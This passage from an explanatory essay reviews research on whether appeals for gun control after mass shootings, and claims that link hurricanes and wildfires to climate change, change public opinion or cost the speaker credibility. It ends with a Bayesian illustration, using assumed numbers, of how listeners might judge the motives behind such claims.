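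Of the responses that Menon's team tested, support for red-flag laws is the closest to an appeal for gun control. It had no effect, even among Republican participants. This is surprising because a Republican who asks for a gun law after a shooting is hard to accuse of using the shooting to promote a cause he already held, so his appeal should have been unusually persuasive. The six policies in the survey were a minimum age for owning a gun, licences to buy one, a duty to lock guns away, a ban on bump stocks and two versions of a red-flag law.

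Support was already high in the group that read nothing, where 77% favoured red-flag laws and 56% favoured banning bump stocks. A majority of Republicans backed every policy except the bump-stock ban, which fell slightly short. High support makes persuasion harder to detect but leaves plenty of room for a fall, and support didn't fall. The experiment is therefore better evidence against backfire than against persuasion.

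Menon told Dolan that the complete lack of effect had surprised the team, and attributed it to political polarisation. An earlier experiment, published in 2013 by Barry and two other researchers, found that people who read a news story about a mass shooting were more likely to support a ban on large-capacity magazines than people who read no story. The two studies used different stories and policies, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But Americans in 2024 had also lived through another decade of mass shootings and arguments about them, and their opinions may have been too settled for one more story to change much.

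The reported results do not include any rating of the politician. The responses didn't include an accusation of exploiting the tragedy, or a Democrat calling for a bill that Democrats had long wanted, which is the case most likely to provoke that accusation.

### Separating the shooting from the appeals

Studies of real shootings are more realistic than experiments, but they capture the event and the advocacy together. The change in public support after a shooting, Δ, is roughly the sum of three effects:

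Δ = E + A + C

Support for gun control after a mass shooting can be affected by the shooting itself and the reporting of it, by the appeals for new laws, and by the replies to those appeals, including the charge of exploitation. The appeals backfire if they themselves reduce support. A before-and-after survey measures only the combined effect of all three.

Appeals for gun control follow mass shootings too quickly for their effects to be separated by date from those of the shootings themselves. Researchers at New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, analysed 785,881 posts on X, formerly Twitter, by 513 members of the Congress that sat in 2021 and 2022. The school reports that mass shootings prompted Democrats to post about guns within roughly two days, while Republicans showed no such response. In the underlying study, *How do mass shootings shape the social media discourse on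 guns*, topics centred on legislation made up about 35% of the content of Democrats' gun posts after shootings, against 10% for Republicans. People polled a week after a shooting have therefore had several days to hear Democrats ask for new laws.

### Do shootings change opinion at all?

Researchers disagree about Δ itself, partly because they compare different groups of people.

In *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, Newman and Hartman combined records of mass shootings with large surveys and found that people who lived closer to a shooting were more likely to want stricter gun laws. They argued that a nearby shooting makes the threat more vivid. The political scientist Brian Schaffner and a co-author later re-examined the effect and found that Democrats tended to become more supportive of gun control after a shooting, while Republicans tended to become less supportive.

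Schaffner argued in Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019) that each shooting sets off an intense debate in which partisans mostly follow their own party's politicians. If he is right, the Republican decline came from listening to Republican leaders and belongs to C in the equation above. An appeal for gun control might still have contributed by provoking Republican leaders to respond, but that is a different process from disgust at the appeal. Recruiting a few Republican allies might help counter the leaders' influence but do little about the disgust.

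Another group of researchers compared people interviewed before and after mass shootings, using the General Social Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of Americans face to face for decades. Between 1987 and 2018, 23 mass shootings happened during the survey's interview periods. The researchers compared 3,243 people interviewed in the two weeks after one of these shootings with 8,016 interviewed earlier in the same year. Interviewers asked everyone whether a person should need a police permit to buy a gun.

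On average, support for permits was 1.5 percentage points higher after a shooting, which is not distinguishable from no change. Support rose by about four points among Democrats and did not change among Republicans or independents. After school shootings, however, it rose by about nine points among both Democrats and Republicans, but not among independents.

These are among the most useful figures on backfire from outside the laboratory. Republicans interviewed in the two weeks after a shooting had been exposed to the shooting, the coverage, the appeals and the accusations, yet on average they were no less supportive of gun permits than before. The appeals could still have backfired, but only if the shooting itself raised Republican support by about as much as the appeals lowered it. That is possible, but harder to believe for school shootings, after which advocates are usually loudest and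 Republican support rose.

The school finding rests on only three shootings, or five if colleges are included, so it could reflect something particular to those events. Parkland was not among them because it happened before the 2018 interviews began. But the nine-point rise is consistent with the HuffPost and CBS polls taken after the Parkland students began campaigning, in which Republicans also moved in that direction.

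Another study, however, found no evidence that mass shootings changed the gun-policy attitudes of people who lived nearby or were surveyed soon afterwards. It also included nearly five million small experiments to measure how much weight people give to gun policy. Shootings generally did not change this weight either, although two shootings with many casualties on consecutive days led people nationwide to rank gun policy as more important.

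### Why the studies disagree

Studies that compare people living near a shooting with people living far away mainly measure the effect of proximity. They miss most of the effect of the national debate, because both groups see it on television. Studies that compare opinion over time include the national debate but may miss a local reaction, since few people in a national sample live near any given shooting. The two kinds of study could therefore reach different results and both be right.

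Another difficulty is that mass shootings tend to happen in areas that are already becoming more liberal, where support for gun control would rise even without a shooting. *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy* (Markarian and Newman, 2024) deals with this better than most studies by examining votes in Washington state. On 23 September 2016, a gunman killed five people at the Cascade Mall in Burlington. Less than seven weeks later, the state voted on Initiative 1491, a red-flag law, which passed with about 69%.

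Two features make this a strong test. Officials had approved the initiative for the ballot before the shooting, so the attack couldn't have affected whether there was a vote. Washington had also voted on background checks in 2014, which showed each precinct's earlier support for gun control. After accounting for that vote, recent partisan trends and demographics, Markarian and Newman estimated that support was 3.1 points higher in precincts within five miles of the mall than in those further away. The effect shrank with distance, to half a point at 20 to 25 miles. Precincts near other malls showed no such rise, so living near a mall didn't explain the effect. Markarian and Newman found the same relationship around three other shootings.

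A three-point gain among people within a few miles adds almost nothing to a statewide total. Elections for office show an even smaller effect. In *Mobilize for Our Lives?*, Hassell, Holbein and Baldwin (2020) used voter records and results from local, state and federal races and found that school shootings had little to no effect on the outcomes. A vote for a candidate also depends on jobs, taxes and healthcare, as Markarian and Newman point out, so people may change their minds about guns without changing whom they vote for.

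Researchers also get smaller effects when they include people who may never have heard of the shooting or the appeals that followed. Many mass shootings receive little national coverage. This probably doesn't fully explain the General Social Survey result, because limiting the analysis to attacks with ten or more deaths left the conclusions largely unchanged. Frequent exposure may matter more. Almost every American had heard about earlier shootings before the interviews began, so the survey measures the effect of one more shooting.

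Emotion may explain some of the remaining variation, but the evidence is mixed. Quartz reports that in the survey taken after the Orlando shooting, highly anxious conservatives were about 20 points more likely than calm ones to think the government could prevent shootings. By contrast, a study of young adults by Jillian Turanovic, Kristin Lloyd and Antonia La Tosa, reported by PsyPost, found that greater fear of mass shootings was associated with more opposition to gun control among Republicans and men. Danger evidently makes some people want fewer guns around and others want their own. Neither study manipulated fear, so neither shows what would happen if an advocate tried to raise it.

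### What people do after a shooting

Changing minds is only one purpose of an appeal. It may also prompt existing supporters to act, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy*, examined 44 public mass shootings between 2011 and 2021, which they grouped into 40 events because some happened close together. They compared daily engagement with gun policy just before and just after each event. They reasoned that nobody could anticipate the date, so any sudden jump must come from the shooting or its immediate aftermath. As a check, they ran the same analysis on searches and tweets about recycling and found no jump.

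After the ten shootings with the most coverage, Google searches for "gun control" rose by an average of 2.2 standard deviations and searches for "gun rights" by 1.9. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect. The number of Twitter posts with each side's hashtag also rose by thousands. The 20 shootings with the least coverage produced no detectable average change in searches or posts.

Searches and hashtags show only attention, because a supporter of gun control may well look up gun rights. Signing a petition is a clearer sign of support. Reny and colleagues obtained daily signature counts for three popular gun control petitions with more than 750,000 signatures in total. A survivor of the Parkland shooting started the largest, a doctor started another the day after the Las Vegas shooting, and a Walmart employee started the third after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. After later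 shootings that received heavy coverage, signatures surged on these petitions but not, on average, on two gun-rights petitions.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the gun-rights petitions were far smaller and one concerned only Maryland law. But the gun control petitions show the benefit of speaking out immediately. Each began as an appeal after a particular tragedy, so people who wanted to act after the next one already had a petition to sign. Several hundred thousand people signed the three petitions, even though critics could fairly describe all of them as using a tragedy to advance a cause.

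Donations followed a more mixed pattern. After the most publicised shootings, the political action committee (PAC, a body that raises money for election campaigns) run by the gun control group Giffords raised more money on average, though not from more donations. The NRA's committee saw no average change in either the amount or the number of donations. However, when Reny and colleagues compared the number of donations to the two sides after each shooting, they found that the NRA's committee gained more after Parkland and three other shootings, including the 2015 attack on a black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The Parkland students' campaign coincided with both rising support for gun laws in the polls and a rush of donations to the NRA's committee.

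Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges* describes a similar response in PAC spending. After fatal school shootings, both gun-rights and gun control PACs quickly put more money into competitive U.S. House races, often offsetting each other. Nonfatal school shootings and mass shootings elsewhere had no such effect.

State legislatures also respond, sometimes by doing the opposite of what advocates want. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting leads to a 15% increase in gun bills introduced in that state over the following year. Which bills become law depends on the party in power, and in states with Republican legislatures the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubles.

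Looser gun laws after a mass shooting don't show that appeals for gun control turned anyone against it, though advocates may see them as the worst backfire of all. Republican legislators and their supporters may have already wanted looser laws and used the shooting as an opportunity to pass them, for example by arguing that armed bystanders could have stopped the attack. If so, they were using the tragedy as they accuse Democrats of doing. If advocates had stayed silent, the laws might still have passed, and only the other side would have been making proposals.

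### Backfire and credibility loss

These results make a large backfire on gun policy unlikely. Appeals that mentioned shootings did not reduce support in any of the experiments, and in the General Social Survey, opponents of gun control were on average no less favourable to it after real shootings. The main evidence for a backfire is the decline among Republicans that Schaffner and his co-author found, which may reflect what Republican politicians said. None of the experiments was large enough to rule out a small backfire in every subgroup. Advocates also have little reason, on this evidence, to expect that an appeal will convert opponents.

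Researchers have barely measured whether advocates lose credibility by making these appeals. The statements in Kantack and Paschall's first experiment had no named author, so it couldn't show whether participants came to distrust the person making the appeal. Guess and Coppock's experiment after Orlando had the same gap. So does the more recent work, since Menon's team reported on policies and causes, and the study of Congress counted politicians' posts without measuring how the public received them.

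The surge in petition signatures and the larger donations to Giffords suggest that supporters, at least, did not lose faith in people who spoke up after a shooting. Signatures and donations don't measure the views of people in the middle, who rarely sign or donate and whose trust an advocate may need later. In wildfire research that did ask participants to rate the speaker, politicians who linked the fires to climate change lost credibility.

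## Do climate claims after hurricanes and wildfires damage the person who makes them?

A politician who links a wildfire to climate change can lose standing with Republicans, who then see the politician as less able to handle such disasters. When scientists make a similar claim, readers on average believe it a little more.

After a wildfire or a hurricane, many listeners reject the claim that climate change contributed to it. Gun control appeals are different, because nobody doubts that the Las Vegas gunman used guns, and the argument is over whether a new law would have stopped him. Listeners who think less of someone for making a climate claim may do so because they think the speaker is wrong about the climate, rather than because the speaker seems to be exploiting a disaster.

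### When a politician makes the link

Hai and Perlman (2022), in *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*, asked why many politicians still hesitated to connect disasters to climate change when the science had grown stronger and they were under pressure to acknowledge it. They analysed press releases from members of Congress and found that politicians had become only slightly more willing to make the connection. They suspected that the hesitation was sensible, because making the link might make a politician less popular and hinder preparation for the next disaster.

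In a survey experiment on a representative sample of American adults, Republicans rated a politician as less capable of addressing weather-related disasters when the politician linked wildfires to climate change. They also became less supportive of efforts to protect against similar disasters in the future.

This is evidence of both credibility loss and backfire. The backfire is more surprising, because protection against fire is useful whatever caused the last one. Even Republicans who doubt climate change have good reason to want it. Mentioning climate change seems to have made a practical question partisan.

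The credibility loss that Hai and Perlman report is narrow. Republicans doubted the official's competence, which is different from thinking the official insincere. Some may have thought that anyone who blames the climate misunderstands what causes fires or is making excuses for a poor response. Talking about climate change can also identify a politician with the other party, and partisans tend to rate opponents lower on most things. Any of these reactions would lower the rating even if nobody felt that the politician had used the victims.

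How much the loss matters depends on whose support the politician needs. It matters less to a Democrat running in a primary than to a governor who wants a Republican county to accept new building rules. The fall in support for protection would also hurt the governor most. A lower survey rating is not yet a lost vote, since an official in office can still look capable during the rest of the disaster response. Hai and Perlman have published their data and code, so others can check their experiment, which is not possible with Mark Penn's private poll on the Wellstone memorial.

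Axios' *Following Trump's lead, Republicans avoid addressing climate change* (2018) reported that Republican lawmakers were mentioning climate change far less than they used to, while Democratic mentions had reached new highs. Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced ‘Climate Hushing’*, an analysis of congressional press releases, found that by 2026 Democrats had also scaled back their mentions of climate change and moved to the cost of energy.

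Politicians may have retreated because they feared a backlash, but there are other possible reasons. Some strategists had concluded from the 2024 presidential election that Democrats should avoid the subject altogether. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Dems Embrace 'Climate Hushing'* also links the change to the surge in oil prices after Trump decided to attack Iran, which made energy bills a more attractive topic. The counts cover every mention of climate change, so they don't show how often politicians connected it to a particular disaster.

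### When a news story makes the link

Conservatives have accused journalists as well as politicians of exploiting disasters. In 2018 the radio presenter Rush Limbaugh suspected the media of using their forecasts for Hurricane Florence to "heighten belief in climate change", according to The Conversation.

Three communication researchers at Ohio State University, Dixon, Bullock and Adams, had by then tested how readers respond to news stories that link disasters to climate change. They ran the experiment with 1,504 volunteers in autumn 2017, during the hurricane and wildfire season. Each participant read a story about a fire, a hurricane or a blizzard, which either emphasised the role of climate change or left it out. The researchers recruited people from areas prone to each type of disaster and gave them a story about that type.

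Participants then answered 11 questions about how far they had resisted the article, including whether they had wanted to "argue back" and whether they had looked for flaws in how it presented its information. Both liberal and conservative climate sceptics resisted more when the story mentioned climate change. Sceptics were also more likely to play down the severity of the disaster. The same stories made the hazard seem more severe to people who accept climate change.

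The Conversation calls this a boomerang effect, meaning that the message pushes people in the opposite direction, and suggests that such reporting may make sceptics more sceptical. The results it describes don't quite show that, because someone can argue with an article throughout and still have the same opinion of climate change afterwards. The lower estimate of severity is a clearer backfire, and possibly a dangerous one, because people who think a hurricane is less serious may be slower to prepare for it. It also resembles what Hai and Perlman found. In both experiments, mentioning climate change made doubters care less about the hazard itself.

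Liberal sceptics resisted too, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation. People's existing beliefs about climate seem to matter apart from party, which supports the idea that some of the damage to a speaker comes from disagreement about the facts.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of speaking early. Dixon and his colleagues chose a season when disasters were on people's minds, but they compared two kinds of story, so their results can't show whether sceptics would have resisted less at a time when disasters were less on their minds. Kantack and Paschall could test timing in their gun control experiment because they ran it both before and after a shooting.

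Most news coverage at the time avoided the problem by not mentioning climate change. According to The Conversation, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen found that 7% of American news stories about hurricanes in 2018 mentioned climate change, compared with about 28% for wildfires and 35% for drought.

### When scientists make the link

*Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that found no backfire. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, then surveyed 10,813 adults in India, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and June 2024.

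The researchers divided participants into six groups. One read a passage about cheetahs. Another read a paragraph on the dangers of heat waves and floods that didn't mention climate change. The other four read the same paragraph with a final sentence saying that, according to scientists, climate change had made heat waves, or floods, at least "3 times" or "200%" more likely in 2023. The researchers used two figures with the same meaning to test whether one was more persuasive, but neither was.

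Each of the four messages increased the share of people who thought climate change had made extreme weather "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. The increases ranged from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with the passage about cheetahs. Messages about floods also changed beliefs about heat waves, and vice versa. The table gives the largest effect that any message had on each outcome, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small.

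| Outcome | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather in 2023 more likely | 0.14 |
| Belief that climate change made that weather worse | 0.16 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.06 |
| Support for government action on climate change | 0.03 |
| Clicking a link to learn more | None detected |

The messages had less effect on outcomes less directly related to what they said. Only the two messages about heat waves increased support for government action, and that increase came from British participants. No message changed support in India or the US. The results in India may be weaker partly because 82% of Indian participants already saw a strong link before reading anything, compared with 59% in Britain and 55% in the US.

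The result for doubters seems to contradict the Ohio State experiment. People who began with weaker beliefs about the link changed their views the most. One heat wave message raised their belief by 0.20 standard deviations, but by only 0.06 among people who were already more convinced than average.

The results probably differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. The Ohio State team asked how much readers had argued with the article, while Thomas-Walters and colleagues asked what participants believed afterwards. A reader can object to a claim and still come to believe it slightly more. The groups studied may also differ. In a sample where most people already saw a strong link, someone with weaker beliefs than average might only be unsure, while the Ohio State results concern people who doubt climate change.

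The messages were also milder than what politicians say during a wildfire. They concerned a whole year's weather, and participants read them several months after that year had ended. The same group had earlier run an American experiment on a single event, the July 2023 heat wave, in which the percentage worked slightly better than the multiple. Even there, the message described how climate change had affected the odds of the heat wave, without asking anyone to vote for or pay for anything.

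Thomas-Walters and colleagues recommend telling all audiences about the link between climate change and these disasters. That is reasonable advice for a weather forecaster or science journalist, but riskier for an elected official, because the experiment didn't ask participants what they thought of the people making the claim. A politician could make the same claim, persuade some listeners that the climate had played a part, and still seem less capable to Republicans.

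### What people conclude for themselves

Many people link extreme weather to climate change without an advocate's prompting. In a 2022 survey, Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans said their community had experienced at least one of five kinds of extreme weather in the past year. Of those, more than eight in ten thought climate change had contributed at least a little. Majorities in both parties held this view, though Democrats were more likely to say it had contributed a lot.

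The type of disaster also matters. Researchers at Oregon State University found that American adults were fairly confident in linking wildfires and heat to climate change, but less confident about hurricanes, floods and tornadoes. Republicans who had suffered from extreme weather were more likely to see a link than those who hadn't. So a politician who blames climate change for a wildfire is telling many listeners something they already suspect, while the same claim about a hurricane is less likely to convince them.

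Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, studied 71,922 people in 68 countries. They found, encouragingly for advocates, that people who linked extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies. Exposure to extreme weather mostly did not predict support. This suggests that living through a flood does little by itself to change someone's politics, and that how they explain the flood matters more.

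Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, found something similar using real choices. In August and September 2025, they had 1,451 Americans choose repeatedly between two options that differed in cash bonus and carbon emissions. The researchers used tradable emission certificates to turn the choices into actual emissions. Participants had to move the mouse over boxes on a screen to reveal the figures, which let the researchers measure how long they looked at the carbon and the money.

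People who blamed extreme weather more strongly on climate change gave more attention to carbon and chose the greener option more often. According to official weather records, an extreme event in the county in the previous month made no detectable difference to the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Republicans were slightly more likely to have had one (48% against 43%) but less inclined to blame climate change, so the gap in blame didn't arise because Democrats had seen worse weather.

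These are correlations, so they don't show that persuading people to blame climate change for a storm would make them support climate policy. People who already worry about climate change are likely both to blame it for the storm and to want the policy. The worry could cause both views, in which case changing one wouldn't change the other.

The three-country experiment gives a rough check, because it changed people's beliefs at random. The heat wave message that used a percentage raised belief in the link by 0.14 standard deviations and support for government action by 0.03. If the message affected support only by changing that belief, the effect of belief on support is

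0.03 / 0.14 ≈ 0.2

so a rise of one full standard deviation in belief would add about a fifth of a standard deviation of support. The margin of error on the 0.03 is wide enough that the true figure could be below 0.1 or above 0.4. An advocate who convinces people of the link can probably expect some gain in policy support, but much less than the gain in belief.

Disasters can also push the two parties further apart on climate change. Naked Capitalism's *Experiencing Natural Disasters Increases Partisan Disagreement on Climate Change* (2024) describes research that compared people's concern about climate change before and after a disaster struck their area. Liberals' concern rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points and conservatives' fell by about 2.5, widening the gap by around 11%. Their views on other policy issues did not diverge in the same way, so this was not just a general increase in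 polarization.

The article suggests that ideologically biased media accounts of disasters are one reason. Some of the conservative decline could come from the appeals (A in the previous section's equation) and some from the replies to them (C). A conservative whose street floods will probably also hear a commentator complain that activists are blaming the flood on climate change. The research doesn't show whether he is reacting to the flood or to the commentator.

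Other studies disagree about whether disasters change opinion at all:

- Arias and Blair, in *In the Eye of the Storm*, had a survey in the field when Hurricane Ian struck in autumn 2022, and found that exposure to the storm raised support for climate action.
- Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, followed the same Americans from 2010 to 2014. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect. A first exposure to fire moved opinion by 0.08 points on a five-point scale, and the effect had gone a year later.
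- 2035 Initiative's *Wildfires make Democrats but not Republicans more likely to vote* summarises research on ballot measures, in which living near a wildfire increased votes for climate policy in Democratic areas only.

The studies cover different periods and outcomes. Visconti and Young's panel ended before Donald Trump first took office, and they note that his presidency may have changed how people react. They also used a question that combined belief in climate change with support for action, so they couldn't tell which of the two the fires had changed.

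In a 2019 survey in California, Hui, Zhao and colleagues found that Republicans were generally more opposed than Democrats to spending public money on wildfire protection, but that those living close to a wildfire were less opposed. In Hai and Perlman's experiment, Republican support for protection fell after a politician brought up climate change. Fire seems to make some Republicans more willing to pay for protection and talk of climate change can make them less willing, but this contrast is only suggestive because it compares a correlation within one state with a national experiment. Still, it gives an official who wants firebreaks a reason to talk about the fire and leave climate change for later.

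### Rapid attribution studies

Climate scientists, unlike most campaigners, can respond to a disaster while it is still in the news by publishing an estimate of climate change's role and the method behind it.

The method compares two probabilities. Scientists estimate how likely an event of a given severity is in today's climate, and how likely it would have been without human-caused warming. The result is a ratio:

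R = P(event, with warming) / P(event, without warming)

If a flood had a 1% chance of happening in any year in the cooler climate and has a 3% chance now, R is 3, and journalists can write in a headline that climate change made it three times as likely. This doesn't mean that climate change caused that particular flood, because one of every three such floods in today's climate would have been expected without it.

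Most scientists once avoided discussing how human activity affected individual weather events, and would say that no single event could be tied to climate change, according to Michael Wehner's *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change* (2023). That began to change after Myles Allen, a scientist whose house in Oxford flooded in January 2003, proposed that the human influence on severe weather could be quantified. Wehner now regards the old disclaimer as untrue.

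The encyclopaedia article *Extreme event attribution* describes how the climate scientist Friederike Otto later set out to answer the question within about two weeks of an event, while it was still in the news. Monika McDermott gave the same reasoning for pressing for gun laws soon after a shooting, though the scientists are publishing findings rather than seeking legislation.

Attribution studies also address one common complaint about advocates. Kyle Wingfield objected that gun control campaigners offer the same remedies whatever the facts. An attribution study, however, may or may not link an event to climate change. Ayesha Tandon (2024), in *Q&A*, a guide on the climate website Carbon Brief, reports that three-quarters of the extremes in all published attribution studies were more intense or more likely because of climate change. Researchers choose which events to study, so that proportion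 can't be applied to extreme weather in general, but research that did not reach this conclusion for a quarter of the extremes does not look like a campaign.

Critics object to both the speed and the certainty of these claims. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, complains that the press is quick to blame disasters on human-induced climate change and that the attributions are coming faster. It cites the Southern California fires of January 2025, when World Weather Attribution, a group that specialises in fast studies, released its analysis before firefighters had fully put out the fires. In *Weather Attribution Alchemy*, the political scientist Roger Pielke lists headlines such as one saying that climate change made a heat wave 35 times more likely. He argues that neither the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, nor the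 underlying research supports such certainty.

Cato's point about timing is weak unless haste made the study less accurate, and publishing while the fires were still burning doesn't show that it did. But an early study hasn't had the months of outside review that a journal would require, so readers have to rely more on the method and the people applying it. Pielke's objection is stronger, because a headline that gives a single multiple leaves out the margin of error and the choices behind the estimate.

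A new review by 14 experts for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine found that scientists had become much better at working out how severe events are linked to climate change, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. The review updates one from 2016 and is quoted as saying that a human influence is now clear in "several important categories of extremes". This supports the field as a whole, but it doesn't establish the accuracy of any particular estimate, published within a fortnight of a disaster, of how many times more likely climate change made it.

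The evidence for climate change's role is also stronger for some disasters than others. The 2016 review, as Eos describes it, found that climate change was partly responsible for worse heat waves, droughts and heavy rain. That list did not include wildfires and hurricanes, which produce the most dramatic pictures. A scientist who makes equally confident claims about every kind of disaster is easier to accuse of advocacy than one who says where the evidence is thin.

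Whether rapid studies make the public trust climate scientists less is an empirical question, which the argument between Pielke and the attribution scientists can't settle. The three-country experiment is relevant because its messages attributed to scientists the kind of result these studies produce. Belief in the link rose in Britain and the US, which would be odd if participants had thought the scientists were exploiting bad weather. But people can accept a claim without trusting the scientists behind it any more than before, and the participants had not recently seen their neighbourhood burn.

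Grow Progress' *Rising Flames* describes a test of messages about the Los Angeles fires. The company divided more than 3,500 American adults into five groups and showed each group one of four messages or a placebo. The two messages that linked the fires to climate change did best. Two-thirds of the placebo group already agreed that climate change was a threat and was making extreme weather worse, but only half of those wanted government action if it meant higher taxes. Grow Progress sells this kind of testing, so it had an interest in a clear result, and comparing messages doesn't show how a governor would fare after delivering one.

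Scientists may find it harder to avoid the charge of advocacy as their results become useful in court. An article republished by SEEC, a group of House Democrats, describes *Suncor v. Boulder*, which Boulder, Colorado, brought in 2018. The Supreme Court is expected to decide whether states and cities can sue energy companies in state courts for damages related to natural disasters. The science is not at issue in the appeal, but the outcome could lead to many similar suits. At least five Republican-led states have passed laws shielding fossil fuel companies from responsibility for climate damage, and Democrats in Congress seized on the National Academies' review. A finding that climate change doubled the chance of a flood could now help one side win money from the other, even if scientists wait a long time to publish it.

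## Why would listeners hold the timing of a claim against the speaker?

People may dislike an early claim about a disaster for any of four reasons. They may suspect that the speaker would have said the same thing whatever had happened. They may find it indecent to argue about policy while families are burying the dead. The claim may threaten a political view they already hold, or they may have picked up the complaint from their party's leaders.

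The reason listeners object matters to an advocate deciding whether to wait. Waiting should help if they find the timing indecent, but it won't remove suspicion of the advocate's motives if, a month later, the advocate says exactly what everyone expected. Suspicion of motive is the best-supported explanation, though most of the evidence comes from research on salespeople and scientists, not campaigners.

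### Suspecting the speaker's motives

Motive inference is a listener's judgement of why a speaker is saying something, and whether they would say it regardless of the facts. Researchers have often studied it in shops, where salespeople have an obvious reason to praise what they sell. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) reports several experiments on when people recognise a salesperson's ulterior motive. When the motive was obvious, both customers and onlookers took it into account. When it was less obvious, distracted customers tended to miss it and thought the salesperson more sincere than undistracted onlookers did.

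Someone watching a senator on the evening news is closer to the onlooker. The senator's motive is also easy to see, because politicians respond to tragedies so predictably. After the Columbine school shooting of April 1999, Democrats in Congress blamed weak gun laws and Republicans blamed violent entertainment. *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution* (Haider-Markel and Joslyn, 2001) points out that both parties chose causes for which they already had policies. Few Americans agreed with either party. In a Gallup poll in the days after the shooting, 20% blamed the killers' parents and families, 2% the entertainment industry and 1% guns.

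It is harder to establish whether speaking early adds to the suspicion. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004) compared flattery before a purchase, when the clerk had something to gain, with flattery after it. People who read about these situations reacted badly to flattery before the purchase, which the clerk's motive justified, but they were also more suspicious than they should have been of flattery afterwards. Customers in a real shop were even less likely to distinguish between the two, and responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered them.

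*Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes the version that Main published with Peter Darke and Darren Dahl, in which 102 people bought sunglasses at a kiosk and then rated the clerk's trustworthiness. Darke thought that people assume the worst even when a flatterer has no obvious motive. If audiences treat advocates the same way, waiting a month may earn an advocate less trust than they hope. The Utøya survivors' experience fits this, since critics objected no matter when the survivors spoke. But the comparison is loose, because a compliment about sunglasses is very different from a claim about what caused a massacre.

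Suspicion can also spread to other people. According to Ray, Darke and Robin Ritchie found in another paper that a deceptive advertisement made people distrust later ones, including those from other sources, and that the effect was still there 24 hours later. An advocate whose early claim turns out to be false could therefore damage others who make similar claims. Rick Kahn's speech at the Wellstone memorial seems to have hurt Walter Mondale, though Kahn deceived nobody.

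A listener may dismiss an advocate as self-serving at first and still be influenced later. In research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, customers recognised a salesperson's flattery as insincere but still viewed the flatterer more favourably in the long term (HKUST, 2010). The customers at the sunglasses kiosk gave their ratings straight after buying, which may partly explain why the two results look so different.

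People expect speakers to take positions that serve their own interests. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) report that when a speaker doesn't, audiences find the speaker more trustworthy and the message more valid. A gun control group would be speaking against its own interest if it said that none of its proposals would have stopped a particular shooting. The added trust may not increase support for a policy, since the Republican politician who backed red-flag laws in Anil Menon's experiment did not raise support for them.

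### An illustration with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how a claim can persuade a listener and also lower their trust in the speaker. Suppose a group known for warning about some cause, X, blames X for a disaster. The listener doesn't know whether the group is honest and follows the evidence, or is opportunist and blames X almost regardless of the evidence. The following numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from any study.

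- An honest group blames X with probability 0.8 if X was the cause, and 0.1 if it was not.
- An opportunist group blames X with probability 0.95 either way.
- Before hearing the claim, the listener thinks there is a 0.3 chance that X was the cause and a 0.5 chance that the group is honest.

The listener can first work out how often each kind of group would blame X:

P(blames X | honest) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

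P(blames X | opportunist) = 0.95

Bayes' rule then gives the listener's trust, meaning the probability that the group is honest, after hearing the claim:

P(honest | blames X) = (0.5 × 0.31) / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.25

The same method gives the listener's new belief about the cause. Averaged over the two kinds of group, the chance of hearing the claim is 0.875 if X was the cause and 0.525 if it was not, so

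P(X | blames X) = (0.3 × 0.875) / (0.3 × 0.875 + 0.7 × 0.525) ≈ 0.42

The table repeats the calculation for a listener who starts out trusting the group much more.

| | Initial trust 0.5 | Initial trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the group blames X | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Trust if an inquiry then confirms X | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Trust if an inquiry then refutes X | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Trust if the group declines to blame X | 0.93 | 0.99 |
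| Belief in X after the group blames X (from 0.30) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Belief in X if the group declines to blame X (from 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both listeners become more convinced that X was the cause and less convinced that the group is honest.

Being right gains the group little trust. When an inquiry confirms X, the first listener's trust recovers only to 0.46, because an opportunist would also have been right. This figure assumes that an honest group sometimes misses X. If honest groups always recognised X, trust would recover to 0.51, which is still a small gain. Being wrong sharply lowers both listeners' trust, and the trusted group loses more in absolute terms, falling from 0.90 to 0.49.

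Declining to blame X earns the group the most trust, but listeners' belief that X was involved falls to about 0.10 because they take the group's restraint as evidence that X was not. That conclusion is right if the group looked into it and found nothing, but if the group was only waiting for the facts, it has misled them.

So far the calculation doesn't depend on when the group speaks. But an honest group would seldom name a cause on the first day, when nobody has much evidence. Suppose it would do so with probability 0.3 if X was the cause and 0.05 if not, while an opportunist is as likely to name X as before. An immediate claim would then reduce the first listener's trust to 0.12 instead of 0.25, and raise belief in X only to 0.35. Here listeners hold the timing against the speaker because they think an honest speaker would have waited. They have less reason to think this if the group can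 show how it reached a quick conclusion, as climate attribution scientists try to do.

#### Do people reason like this?

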